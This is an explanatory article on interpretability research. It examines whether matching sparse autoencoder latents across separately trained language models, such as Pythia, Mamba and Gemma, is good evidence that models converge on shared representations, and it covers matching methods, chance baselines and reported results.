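# Sparse autoencoder feature matching as evidence that AI models converge on shared representations

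## What does it mean to say that models converge?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether networks that start from different random weights come to represent their inputs in the same way. For language models, one line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small additional network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few units out of thousands. Many of these units seem to stand for one recognisable thing, such as French text or legal language. Researchers train an SAE on each of several language models and pair the units that are active on the same words. Some take these pairs as evidence that AI models converge, meaning that they come to represent the world alike as they grow.

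### Activations, features and superposition

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a program called the tokenizer splits the text into them. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running list, called the residual stream. SAEs are usually trained on this list. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares models including Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 entries for each token.

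An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and many researchers think that each feature has its own direction in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, where $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the features and $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are their directions. They admit that "feature" is hard to define. Their preferred working definition is a property that any sufficiently large network will reliably represent with its own neuron. This definition already assumes a good deal of convergence, so it is not a neutral basis for testing whether models converge.

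A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and many neurons carry more than one feature. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

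The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference, in which one active feature makes others look faintly active. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, because rare features seldom occur together.

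Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that were given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so superposition in large language models is a well-motivated hypothesis, not an established fact.

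If this is right, two networks could hold exactly the same features and still have no matching neurons, because each could spread the features over its neurons differently.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after turning it into an intermediate code. In an SAE the code usually has many more entries than the activation, but for any one token nearly all of them must be zero. Each entry is a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the strength of latent $i$ on an activation $x$ as

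$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a vector of length one that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

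$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error is smaller when the copy is more accurate. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the latents' total strength, which pushes most latents to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

A toy example shows how three features can fit into two dimensions. Activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three latents whose decoder directions lie 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for French, $(-0.5, 0.866)$ for legal language and $(-0.5, -0.866)$ for computer code. The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions. A token of everyday French has the activation $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with these directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative values to zero,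 which leaves strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.2.

Suppose a token from a French contract has French at strength 2 and legal language at strength 1. Its activation is $(1.5, 0.866)$ and the three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE therefore registers French at 1.5, but no latent registers legal language, even though that feature is in the activation. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9.

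The penalty also distorts strengths. On the everyday French token, a strength of 1.95 gives a lower loss than the correct value of 2, because it reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several designs that enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent counts as inactive.

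Real SAEs follow the same arithmetic at a larger scale. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. At any size, the loss rewards only accurate copying and sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that recovering the structure the model actually uses is a separate goal. A latent is a unit of the SAE and may not correspond to a feature of the model, so a match between two latents is evidence about the models only to the extent that the latents track features.

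### From convergent learning to universality

The question is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. The researchers then matched each neuron with one in another network by correlating their activity over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly, while the worst reached only about 0.3. Some features appeared reliably across networks, and others appeared in only one. Groups of neurons in different networks also tended to cover the same small region of the activation space but divide it up differently.

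Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim, now called universality, that analogous features and analogous connections between them form across models and tasks. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image classifier. If universality held in its strongest sense, they suggested, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features. They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They also noted that different features can be highly correlated, a problem researchers still face. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, would be highly correlated because dogs have fur.

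In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the claim on a task simple enough to have a known answer. Their small networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to work out which single shuffle of five objects equals two shuffles in a row. Such shuffles can be encoded as matrices in a small number of basic ways, and any suitable selection of these encodings solves the task. Every network they examined used the same general method of multiplying these matrices, but which encodings a network used, and how many, varied with the random seed, even when the data and design were identical.

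The paper therefore distinguishes weak from strong universality. Under weak universality, all networks follow the same principles, but the features each one uses to implement them are somewhat arbitrary. Under strong universality, the same features arise in every network trained in a similar way. The results support the weak form and are evidence against the strong form, at least for small networks on an artificial task.

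In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the best-correlated neuron in every other version over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a null baseline, the score a method gives when the effect being tested for is absent. Here, the baseline was the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other version's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other versions, exceeded 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons passed in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16% in the small one. They had chosen the most favourable conditions, with the same data and architecture, so they expected models that differed more to have less in common. They also concede that no principle dictates the 0.5 threshold.

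The neurons that pass may be disproportionately important. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), switching off the universal neurons changed the predictions of GPT-2 models, while switching off all the others had little effect.

A figure of 1 to 5% could mean that the models share few features, or that they share many but superposition hides them from a comparison of single neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs to tell these possibilities apart. If SAE latents track features better than neurons do, shared features should show up as matched latents. Bricken and colleagues also argued that finding the same features in different models would suggest that the features were real and not just products of the SAE. However, they noted that SAEs might also produce the same artefacts consistently, which weakens this inference considerably.

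### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Universality concerns what networks have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and models supposedly recover the world that casts them.

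The authors offer three reasons to expect this.

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve a hundred tasks than can serve ten, so each added task narrows the options. Predicting the next token covers a great many tasks at once, since the text may be a proof, a recipe or a contract.
- **Large capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Small models miss it and settle in different places.
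- **A bias to simplicity.** Large models could still compute the same outputs by different and needlessly complicated routes. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, however, and the authors expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

Each of these arguments for convergence has a gap. The pressure from many tasks applies to any models that share their tasks, so it would push two models trained on the same web pages toward the same solution whether or not that solution describes the world well. The capacity argument assumes that a single best representation exists. The effect of simplicity was weaker than Chughtai and colleagues expected, as their networks showed only a loose tendency to learn the simpler of the available representations. Their networks were tiny, though, and the hypothesis is about large ones.

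Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Events happen in sequence, and each kind of data records every event in its own format without losing anything. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity that the best such model assigns to two observations $a$ and $b$, measured by multiplying their representations together, equals, up to a constant,

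$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Because every format records every event, it is the same for pictures and words, and a model trained on either learns the same pattern of similarities.

Real data lose information about the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* asks how a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and concedes that its proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accepts both the observed convergence and the mathematics, but objects that the mathematical result is a statistic about which data occur together and doesn't require a Platonic interpretation.

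The hypothesis soon merged with the older idea. Lan and colleagues, who compare SAEs across language models, cite Huh and colleagues as their source for the universality hypothesis. But Huh and colleagues measured whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another, and they did not use SAEs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) has since challenged those measurements. Matched SAE latents are a different kind of evidence, so showing how they bear on the hypothesis takes a separate argument.

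### Four claims in one

"Models converge" bundles together four claims:

1. Similarity: separately trained models represent many of the same features.
2. Independence: this similarity does not come from materials the models share or from the tools researchers use to compare them.
3. Growth: the similarity increases as models become larger and more capable.
4. World structure: what the models share is the structure of the world, and not merely the structure of their training data.

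Evidence for similarity is the easiest to collect but establishes the least. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a standard score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, where 1 means identical. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. Some similarity evidently comes from the architecture. The result concerns whole activations, not SAE latents, but it shows why independence must be tested separately.

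The inputs used for a comparison can also mislead. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation always depends on both the model and the data it is processing, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why two representations agree. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ask whether the apparent convergence is partly due to the datasets that researchers habitually use. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a research community with shared goals and hardware may also build similar models for social reasons.

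Models' features can become more similar as model size increases even if the models are not independent. For example, if each generation of larger models trained on a larger portion of the same internet, their training sets would overlap more, and feature similarity might rise with model size for that reason alone.

World structure is the hardest of the four to support. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that similarity between models cannot support the strong reading, drawing on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs whenever a dog is in view also occurs with a certain pattern of reflected light, and perhaps with a horse in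 bad light, so correlation alone cannot establish which of these the state represents. Similarly, a latent that is active on the word "Paris" in two models may track the city, the word, or the words that usually appear near it, and agreement between the models is not enough to determine which. Landau and Keren think the answer would have to come from how the model uses the representation.

### When a match counts as evidence

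A match supports convergence only as far as it is likelier under convergence than under the rival explanations. In the language of probability, with $C$ for convergence, $R$ for a rival and $M$ for the observed match,

$$\frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(R \mid M)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid R)}$$

The evidence affects the odds only through the last fraction. If a match has a 90% chance of appearing under convergence and a 30% chance under the rival hypothesis, seeing it triples the odds in favour of convergence. If both chances are 90%, seeing it doesn't change the odds, however impressive the match looks.

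Bricken and colleagues report a match of this uninformative kind, with a correlation of 0.98, between latents from two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Both latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* that is common in the citations of their training text. Two models converging on the structure of the world might both have such a latent, but so would any two models trained on that text, and we can't tell from the match which explanation is right. A match between models with no training text in common would be stronger evidence of convergence on the structure of the world.

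Null baselines help to estimate how often matches would appear without convergence. One baseline rarely covers every alternative explanation. For instance, random pairings of latents show how many matches chance produces, but they don't measure the effect of shared training text. Several of these explanations can be true at once, alongside real convergence, so the practical question is often how many matches remain after accounting for all of them.

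Four rivals have the strongest claim to the matches found so far:

- Autoencoder artefacts: SAEs with similar designs and similar training may carve similar latents out of different models, whatever features those models use.
- Text statistics: word frequencies and common word pairings leave regularities in the activations of any network that processes text, and an SAE can turn these into latents even if the network has learned nothing.
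- Tokenizers: models that cut text into the same pieces receive the same units, and a latent that responds to one particular piece will easily find a partner.
- Training data: models that learned from the same documents may share features that reflect those documents, including their oddities, and not the world the documents describe.

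## How are features of two models matched?

Most studies use post-hoc matching, in which researchers train a separate SAE for each model and pair the latents afterwards. The alternative is a joint dictionary, a single set of latents trained on several models at once. In post-hoc matching, researchers have to choose which text to use, how to pair the latents and which pairs to discard. Some of these choices change the resulting scores a great deal.

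### From shared text to correlations

Post-hoc matching has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activation of each token at a chosen layer.
2. Pass the activations through each model's own SAE and record how strong every latent is on every token. This gives each latent a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
3. Correlate each list from the first SAE with each list from the second.
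4. Pair the latents whose lists correlate most strongly.

The lists must line up token by token, so the two models normally need the same tokenizer. Lan and colleagues compared only models that share one. Their SAEs for Pythia, a family of small open language models from the research group EleutherAI, have 32,768 latents each, so step 3 produces about a billion correlations for every pair of layers.

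Write $a_i(t)$ for the strength of latent $i$ of the first SAE on token $t$, and $b_j(t)$ for the strength of latent $j$ of the second. Their Pearson correlation over $N$ tokens is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)\big(b_j(t)-\bar b_j\big)}{\sigma_{a_i}\,\sigma_{b_j}}$$

where the bars mark averages and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two latents rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, summarise each latent by its maximum pairwise Pearson correlation, the highest value it reaches with any candidate:

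$$\text{MPPC}_i = \max_j \, r_{ij}$$

One study compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model of a different design, on a million tokens. The match for each Pythia latent could come from any of Mamba's 24 layers, so each had almost 590,000 candidates.

Suppose the text has 30,000 tokens, the amount Lan and colleagues used for Pythia. Two latents are active on 30 tokens each, always at strength 1, and 24 of those tokens are the same for both. The average of their product is 24/30,000, or 0.0008. Subtracting the product of their averages, 0.001 × 0.001, leaves a covariance of 0.000799. Each latent has a variance of 0.000999, so the correlation is 0.000799/0.000999, or about 0.80. For latents that are active this rarely, the correlation nearly equals the share of each latent's active tokens on which the other is also active, here 24 of 30.

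Differences in strength lower the correlation. Suppose two latents were active on exactly the same 30 tokens, but one had strength 1 on the first 15 and 3 on the other 15, while the other latent had the reverse. Their correlation would be only 0.60. This can easily happen with a latent for a broad theme, because two models may both represent the theme but respond most strongly to different passages. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a pair with a higher correlation isn't necessarily closer in meaning.

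The calculation must include tokens on which only one of the two latents is active. The first example has 12 such tokens, and they are the only evidence that the latents differ. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) keeps such tokens for this reason.

### Choosing partners

The simplest rule gives each latent its best partner, even if another latent has already chosen the same one. A one-to-one rule allows each latent only one partner. The two can disagree, as a case with two latents on each side shows:

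| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best-partner pairing matches both A1 and A2 to B1, leaving B2 unmatched, and the average correlation is 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.70, even though A1 and B1 are the most strongly correlated pair. A greedy one-to-one rule would pair A1 with B1 first, leaving A2 with B2, for an average of 0.50.

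Best-partner pairing never gives a lower average than one-to-one pairing, so Ognev and colleagues use its average as an upper bound for any one-to-one pairing. The pairs also depend on which model you start from. For example, B1's best partner is A1, but A2's best partner is B1. Some researchers therefore keep only mutual best partners, which raises the average by leaving out the latents that are hardest to match. For two SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained on one model from different seeds, the typical correlation was 0.770 for best partners and 0.871 for mutual best partners.

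In large dictionaries the choice of algorithm often matters less than in this example. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with the most similar latent in the other dictionary. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.978 between the scores from Hungarian and greedy matching. One exception comes from Lan and colleagues, who pair each latent with its most similar counterpart and then remove the cases in which several latents share a partner. This changed the similarity score only slightly for most pairs of layers, but for one pair it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

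Both rules give a latent the best available partner even if it has no real counterpart, so researchers need a further test of whether a pair counts as a match. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same model and paired the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and the similarity was at least 0.7 in each. The similarity threshold is needed because, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, agreement between two pairings is weaker evidence than close recovery of the feature itself.

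Pairing also assumes that both SAEs divide concepts into features the same way. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for French, and another splits it into a latent for formal French and a latent for informal French, each covering half of the original's squared activation. The general latent then correlates at only about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, with each narrower one. If it were split into four equal parts, the correlation would fall to 0.5. The narrower latents together capture everything the general one does, but a one-to-one rule can match at most one of them to it.

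Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use optimal transport, which can match one latent to several counterparts in different proportions. They give each latent a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared strength. They then compute how to move the mass of one dictionary onto the other with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving mass between two latents is larger the less they are active together. In one comparison, two latents both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first latent's mass (98.75%) went to the second, but it made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. A yes-or-no match would not show this asymmetry.

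### Why decoder directions need more work

Correlation compares when latents are active. If two SAEs are trained at the same place in the same model, a simpler method is to compare their latents' decoder directions, the vectors that the latents add to the reconstruction. These directions lie in the same space, so researchers can take the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

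Comparing features by their cosine is meaningless between models. The smallest Pythia model that Lan and colleagues used has a residual stream of 512 dimensions and the next has 768, so the cosine between their features is undefined. Models of equal size would still have a problem, because each learns its own axes during training. If one model represents French along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0, 1)$, the cosine is 0, even though the two spaces might match exactly after a 90-degree rotation.

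Even within one model, two latents can match perfectly by decoder direction and not at all by activity, or the reverse. For example, one SAE's latent for formal French and another's latent for informal French could have the same decoder direction but never be active together. Two other latents could always be active together but have decoder directions at right angles. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that both cases are possible even when the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. A study that pairs latents by activity may therefore find different matches from one that pairs them by direction.

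### Scoring the two spaces

Lan and colleagues get around the problem of axes by comparing how latents are arranged within each model. They first pair the latents by correlation, then put the decoder directions into two matrices, one for each model, with partners in the same row. They then measure whether the rows are arranged similarly in both spaces. If they are, and the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies the same method to two sizes of Gemma-2.

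Two measures score the arrangements. The first is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It begins by finding the directions along which the rows of each matrix vary most and discarding the rest, which leaves two smaller matrices $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $U_X$ and one of the columns of $U_Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It repeats the search for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation over the $k$ pairs of sums:

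$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \text{corr}\big(U_X\alpha_m,\; U_Y\beta_m\big)$$

where $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the weights.

The second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every two rows within each matrix, $D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$, and compares the two sets of distances using Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means the distances come in the same order in both spaces.

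Suppose four latents in one model lie at the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit tall, and their partners in the other model lie at the same corners of a rectangle 1 unit wide and 2 units tall. If SVCCA keeps both directions, it gives a perfect score of 1, because stretching the axes turns one rectangle into the other. RSA gives only 0.5, because latents that were 1 unit apart are now 2 units apart, and those that were 2 units apart are now 1 unit apart. If SVCCA kept just one direction in each space, its score would fall to 0, because it would keep the horizontal direction in the first model and the vertical direction in the second, and the latents' positions along these two directions are uncorrelated.

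SVCCA ignores distances and everything in the directions it discards. RSA is stricter, but it uses only the order of the distances, not their sizes. Both leave out latents that are not in the matrices, and neither measures how a latent affects the model's output. The two scores can differ widely. For one pair of Gemma layers, Lan and colleagues report an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195.

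The second stage partly checks the first, because the correlations come from activity and the scores come from weights. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs could have a fairly high average correlation, such as 0.6, but still have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

### Matches that arise by chance

Each latent is matched with the most correlated of thousands of candidates, so some correlation will appear even if the two models have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues note that taking the maximum biases the result upwards. The size of the bias depends mainly on how rare the latents are.

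Suppose a latent is active on 30 of the 30,000 tokens, and the other SAE has 32,768 latents, each active on 30 tokens picked at random. On average, a candidate shares only 0.03 tokens with the first latent. But about 13 candidates will share two or more by chance, so the best partner typically correlates at 2/30, or about 0.07. A real pair that correlates at 0.80 would not be mistaken for a chance match.

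Now let every latent be active on only two tokens. A given candidate has about 4 chances in 30,000 of sharing one of them, so about four of the 32,768 candidates will. Each of these correlates at about 0.5. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Tokens on which each latent is active | Usual correlation of the best chance partner |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 (in about two cases out of three) |

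A correlation of 0.5 is strong evidence that two latents match if each is active 30 times, but no evidence if each is active only twice. In EleutherAI's SAEs for Pythia, many latents must be active only a few times in 30,000 tokens. These SAEs allow 16 active latents per token, so a latent is active about 15 times on average over that sample, and some are active far more often.

Real text makes the problem worse, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Lan and colleagues' 30,000 tokens are 100 passages of up to 300 tokens each. If one passage is about chess, a latent for chess openings and a latent for Russian surnames may both be active 20 times in it and nowhere else in the sample. The two would look like a match supported by 20 activations, but all 20 come from one passage. Suvorikova and colleagues treat the document as the unit of evidence for this kind of reason.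 Even so, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimate.

A larger sample makes correlations with chance partners much weaker. A latent that is active twice in 30,000 tokens would be active about 67 times in a million, and its best chance partner would then correlate with it at about 0.03, even among the 590,000 candidates that Wang and colleagues searched. Ognev and colleagues require both latents to be active at least 10 times. Researchers can also choose partners on one half of the text and measure the correlation on the other half, where a partner found by luck would usually score near zero. Suvorikova and colleagues use such a split when they select individual latents for study.

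Dictionaries seem to differ most in their rare latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents active least often were the ones that no other SAE shared. In most of Suvorikova and colleagues' comparisons, latents with about 10% of the total squared strength accounted for 28–40% of the measured difference between dictionaries. A study that drops rare latents by setting a minimum count will have more trustworthy matches, but it will also report more agreement than the full dictionaries contain.

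Chance matches probably don't explain Lan and colleagues' SVCCA scores. The scores remained similar when they tripled the sample to 90,000 tokens. Features paired by chance also would not be expected to occupy similar positions in the two spaces, so they should lower an SVCCA score. Chance matches are a bigger problem for studies that report the correlations themselves.

### What filters do to a score

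Lan and colleagues don't score all the pairs they find. Besides removing shared partners, they apply three filters:

- They drop pairs in which a latent's five strongest tokens include punctuation, a space, a line break or a marker such as the end of a text.
- They keep a pair only if the two latents have at least one of their five strongest tokens in common.
- They drop pairs that correlate below 0.1.

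The first filter is reasonable because two latents can have the same strongest token but track different things. A latent that is active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be tracking names, while one that is active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may be tracking food, so pairing them would be a mistake. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same small model, filtering out latents for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven other tokens, chosen at random, left it at 0.73, so the gain came from removing the full-stop and padding latents rather than from having fewer pairs.

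The second filter is harder to defend when the goal is to measure similarity, because it keeps only pairs that already agree. It also removes few chance matches between rare latents. For example, two latents might each be active on two tokens of a sample, with one token in common. If the lists of strongest tokens come from that same sample, the shared token is among the five strongest for both latents, so the pair passes. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair also passes the third filter.

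About 20% of the pairs typically passed all the filters in the main experiments. A score of 0.70 describes only how the features in those pairs are arranged, and the rest of the dictionaries could be arranged in any way. Lan and colleagues accept this and claim only that similar subspaces exist. The method does not support treating the score as a measure of similarity between two whole models.

### What a random pairing tests

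To test whether a score is higher than chance, Lan and colleagues keep the same latents, shuffle the pairs at random many times and recompute the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing, and they count a result as meaningful if its p-value is below 0.05.

The shuffles are essential for small groups of latents, which get higher scores by chance. In two Pythia models, the average shuffled SVCCA score was 0.05 for 228 latents about time and 0.15 for 24 latents about emotions. For a group of $n$ latents, these averages stay close to $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$, the expected size of the correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers. This suggests that the scores depend on very few directions in each space, perhaps one.

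A higher score can also be weaker evidence if it comes from a smaller group of latents. Between two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, which was not significant (p = 0.07), while 51 latents about nature scored only 0.30, which was significant (p = 0.01). Raw scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Ognev and colleagues report an SVCCA score of 0.34 for the decoder directions of a joint dictionary, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. That shuffled score is nearly 20 times the 0.009 that Lan and colleagues found for their two Gemma-2 models.

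A low p-value shows that latents active together also tend to occupy related positions, but it doesn't measure how similar the two spaces are. With thousands of latents, even a weak similarity will score higher than every shuffled pairing. The RSA score of 0.195 is more than 400 times the shuffled average of 0.0004, but a rank correlation of 0.195 means that the order of distances in one model accounts for less than 4% of the variation in their order in the other.

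Shuffling also does not help explain why the pairing matters. Every shuffle uses the same trained SAEs, models and text as the real matching, so their contribution is present on both sides of the comparison. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in another SAE of the same image model. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, compared with 54 to 356 of the 512 matched pairs in each of three settings. The paper still concludes that this control does not isolate any effect of what the decoders had learned, because it changes only the matching.

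Shuffled pairs are also too easy a comparison for the correlations from the first stage. Ognev and colleagues shuffle latents only among others that are active about equally often, so common latents aren't paired with rare ones, and the shuffled pairs correlate at about 0. But these partners are picked at random, whereas each real partner is the best match among thousands. A fair baseline also has to search for the best chance partner. In the example with latents active on two tokens, that partner would correlate at 0.5, while a random one would almost always correlate at about 0.

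To estimate how well latents match by chance, Wang and colleagues searched for each Pythia latent's best partner in a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity as the one trained on Mamba. They repeated the search 16 times and estimated that the average best correlation had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. Comparing a reported average with 0.196 is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero.

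## How similar are the features of separately trained models?

In the main post-hoc studies, the activity of a typical latent in one small language model has a correlation of about 0.7 with that of its match in another, compared with about 0.2 by chance. The positions of matched latents in the two activation spaces agree much less. All these comparisons use models that share a tokenizer, and several use models trained on the same text. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models' features are similar than that models converge on the same features.

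### Two copies of a small transformer

Bricken and colleagues compared features under conditions very favourable to finding similarity. They trained two one-layer transformers of the same design on the same text, changing only the random seed, and then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each model's layer of 512 neurons. They paired each latent in the first SAE with the most strongly correlated latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons paired in the same way.

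The SAEs therefore revealed similarity that comparing neurons had missed, as superposition would predict. But half of the latents had no partner above 0.72, even though the models were nearly as alike as two separately trained models can be. The transformers may have learned partly different features, or the SAEs may have split the same features differently, as in the French example above. The researchers found such splitting in their own dictionaries. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

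Bricken and colleagues also tested whether matched latents affect predictions in the same way. In a one-layer model, each latent directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Two latents for Arabic script correlated at 0.91 in their activity but only 0.23 in these effects. The "pone" latents correlated at 0.98 in their activity but negatively in their effects. The researchers attribute most of this disagreement to noise among tokens that the models would never predict. Both "pone" latents strongly favour only the full stop that comes next in a citation.

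To reduce the noise, they multiplied each latent's strength on a token by its effect on the token that actually came next. On this measure, latents that were active together also tended to help predict the same tokens. The test is not fully independent of the original matching, because a latent's strength is used in both calculations.

The researchers describe agreement between two seeds as the least universality one could hope for. They believe many of their features are universal in a deeper sense, because other researchers had reported similar ones, such as detectors for hexadecimal numbers, German and French. Their latents for countries vaguely resembled neurons in a model of images and text, but they found no clear counterpart to that model's emotion neurons. These informal comparisons don't measure what share of the latents would recur in very different models.

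### A transformer and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, so each token can draw directly on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Instead of attention, Mamba-130M uses a running summary of the text, which it updates at every token. Both models have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24.

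The average correlation between a Pythia latent and its best match in Mamba was 0.681. More than 55% of the latents had a match above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the average was 0.725 when they matched Pythia's latents to those of a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.806 when they matched them to those of a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

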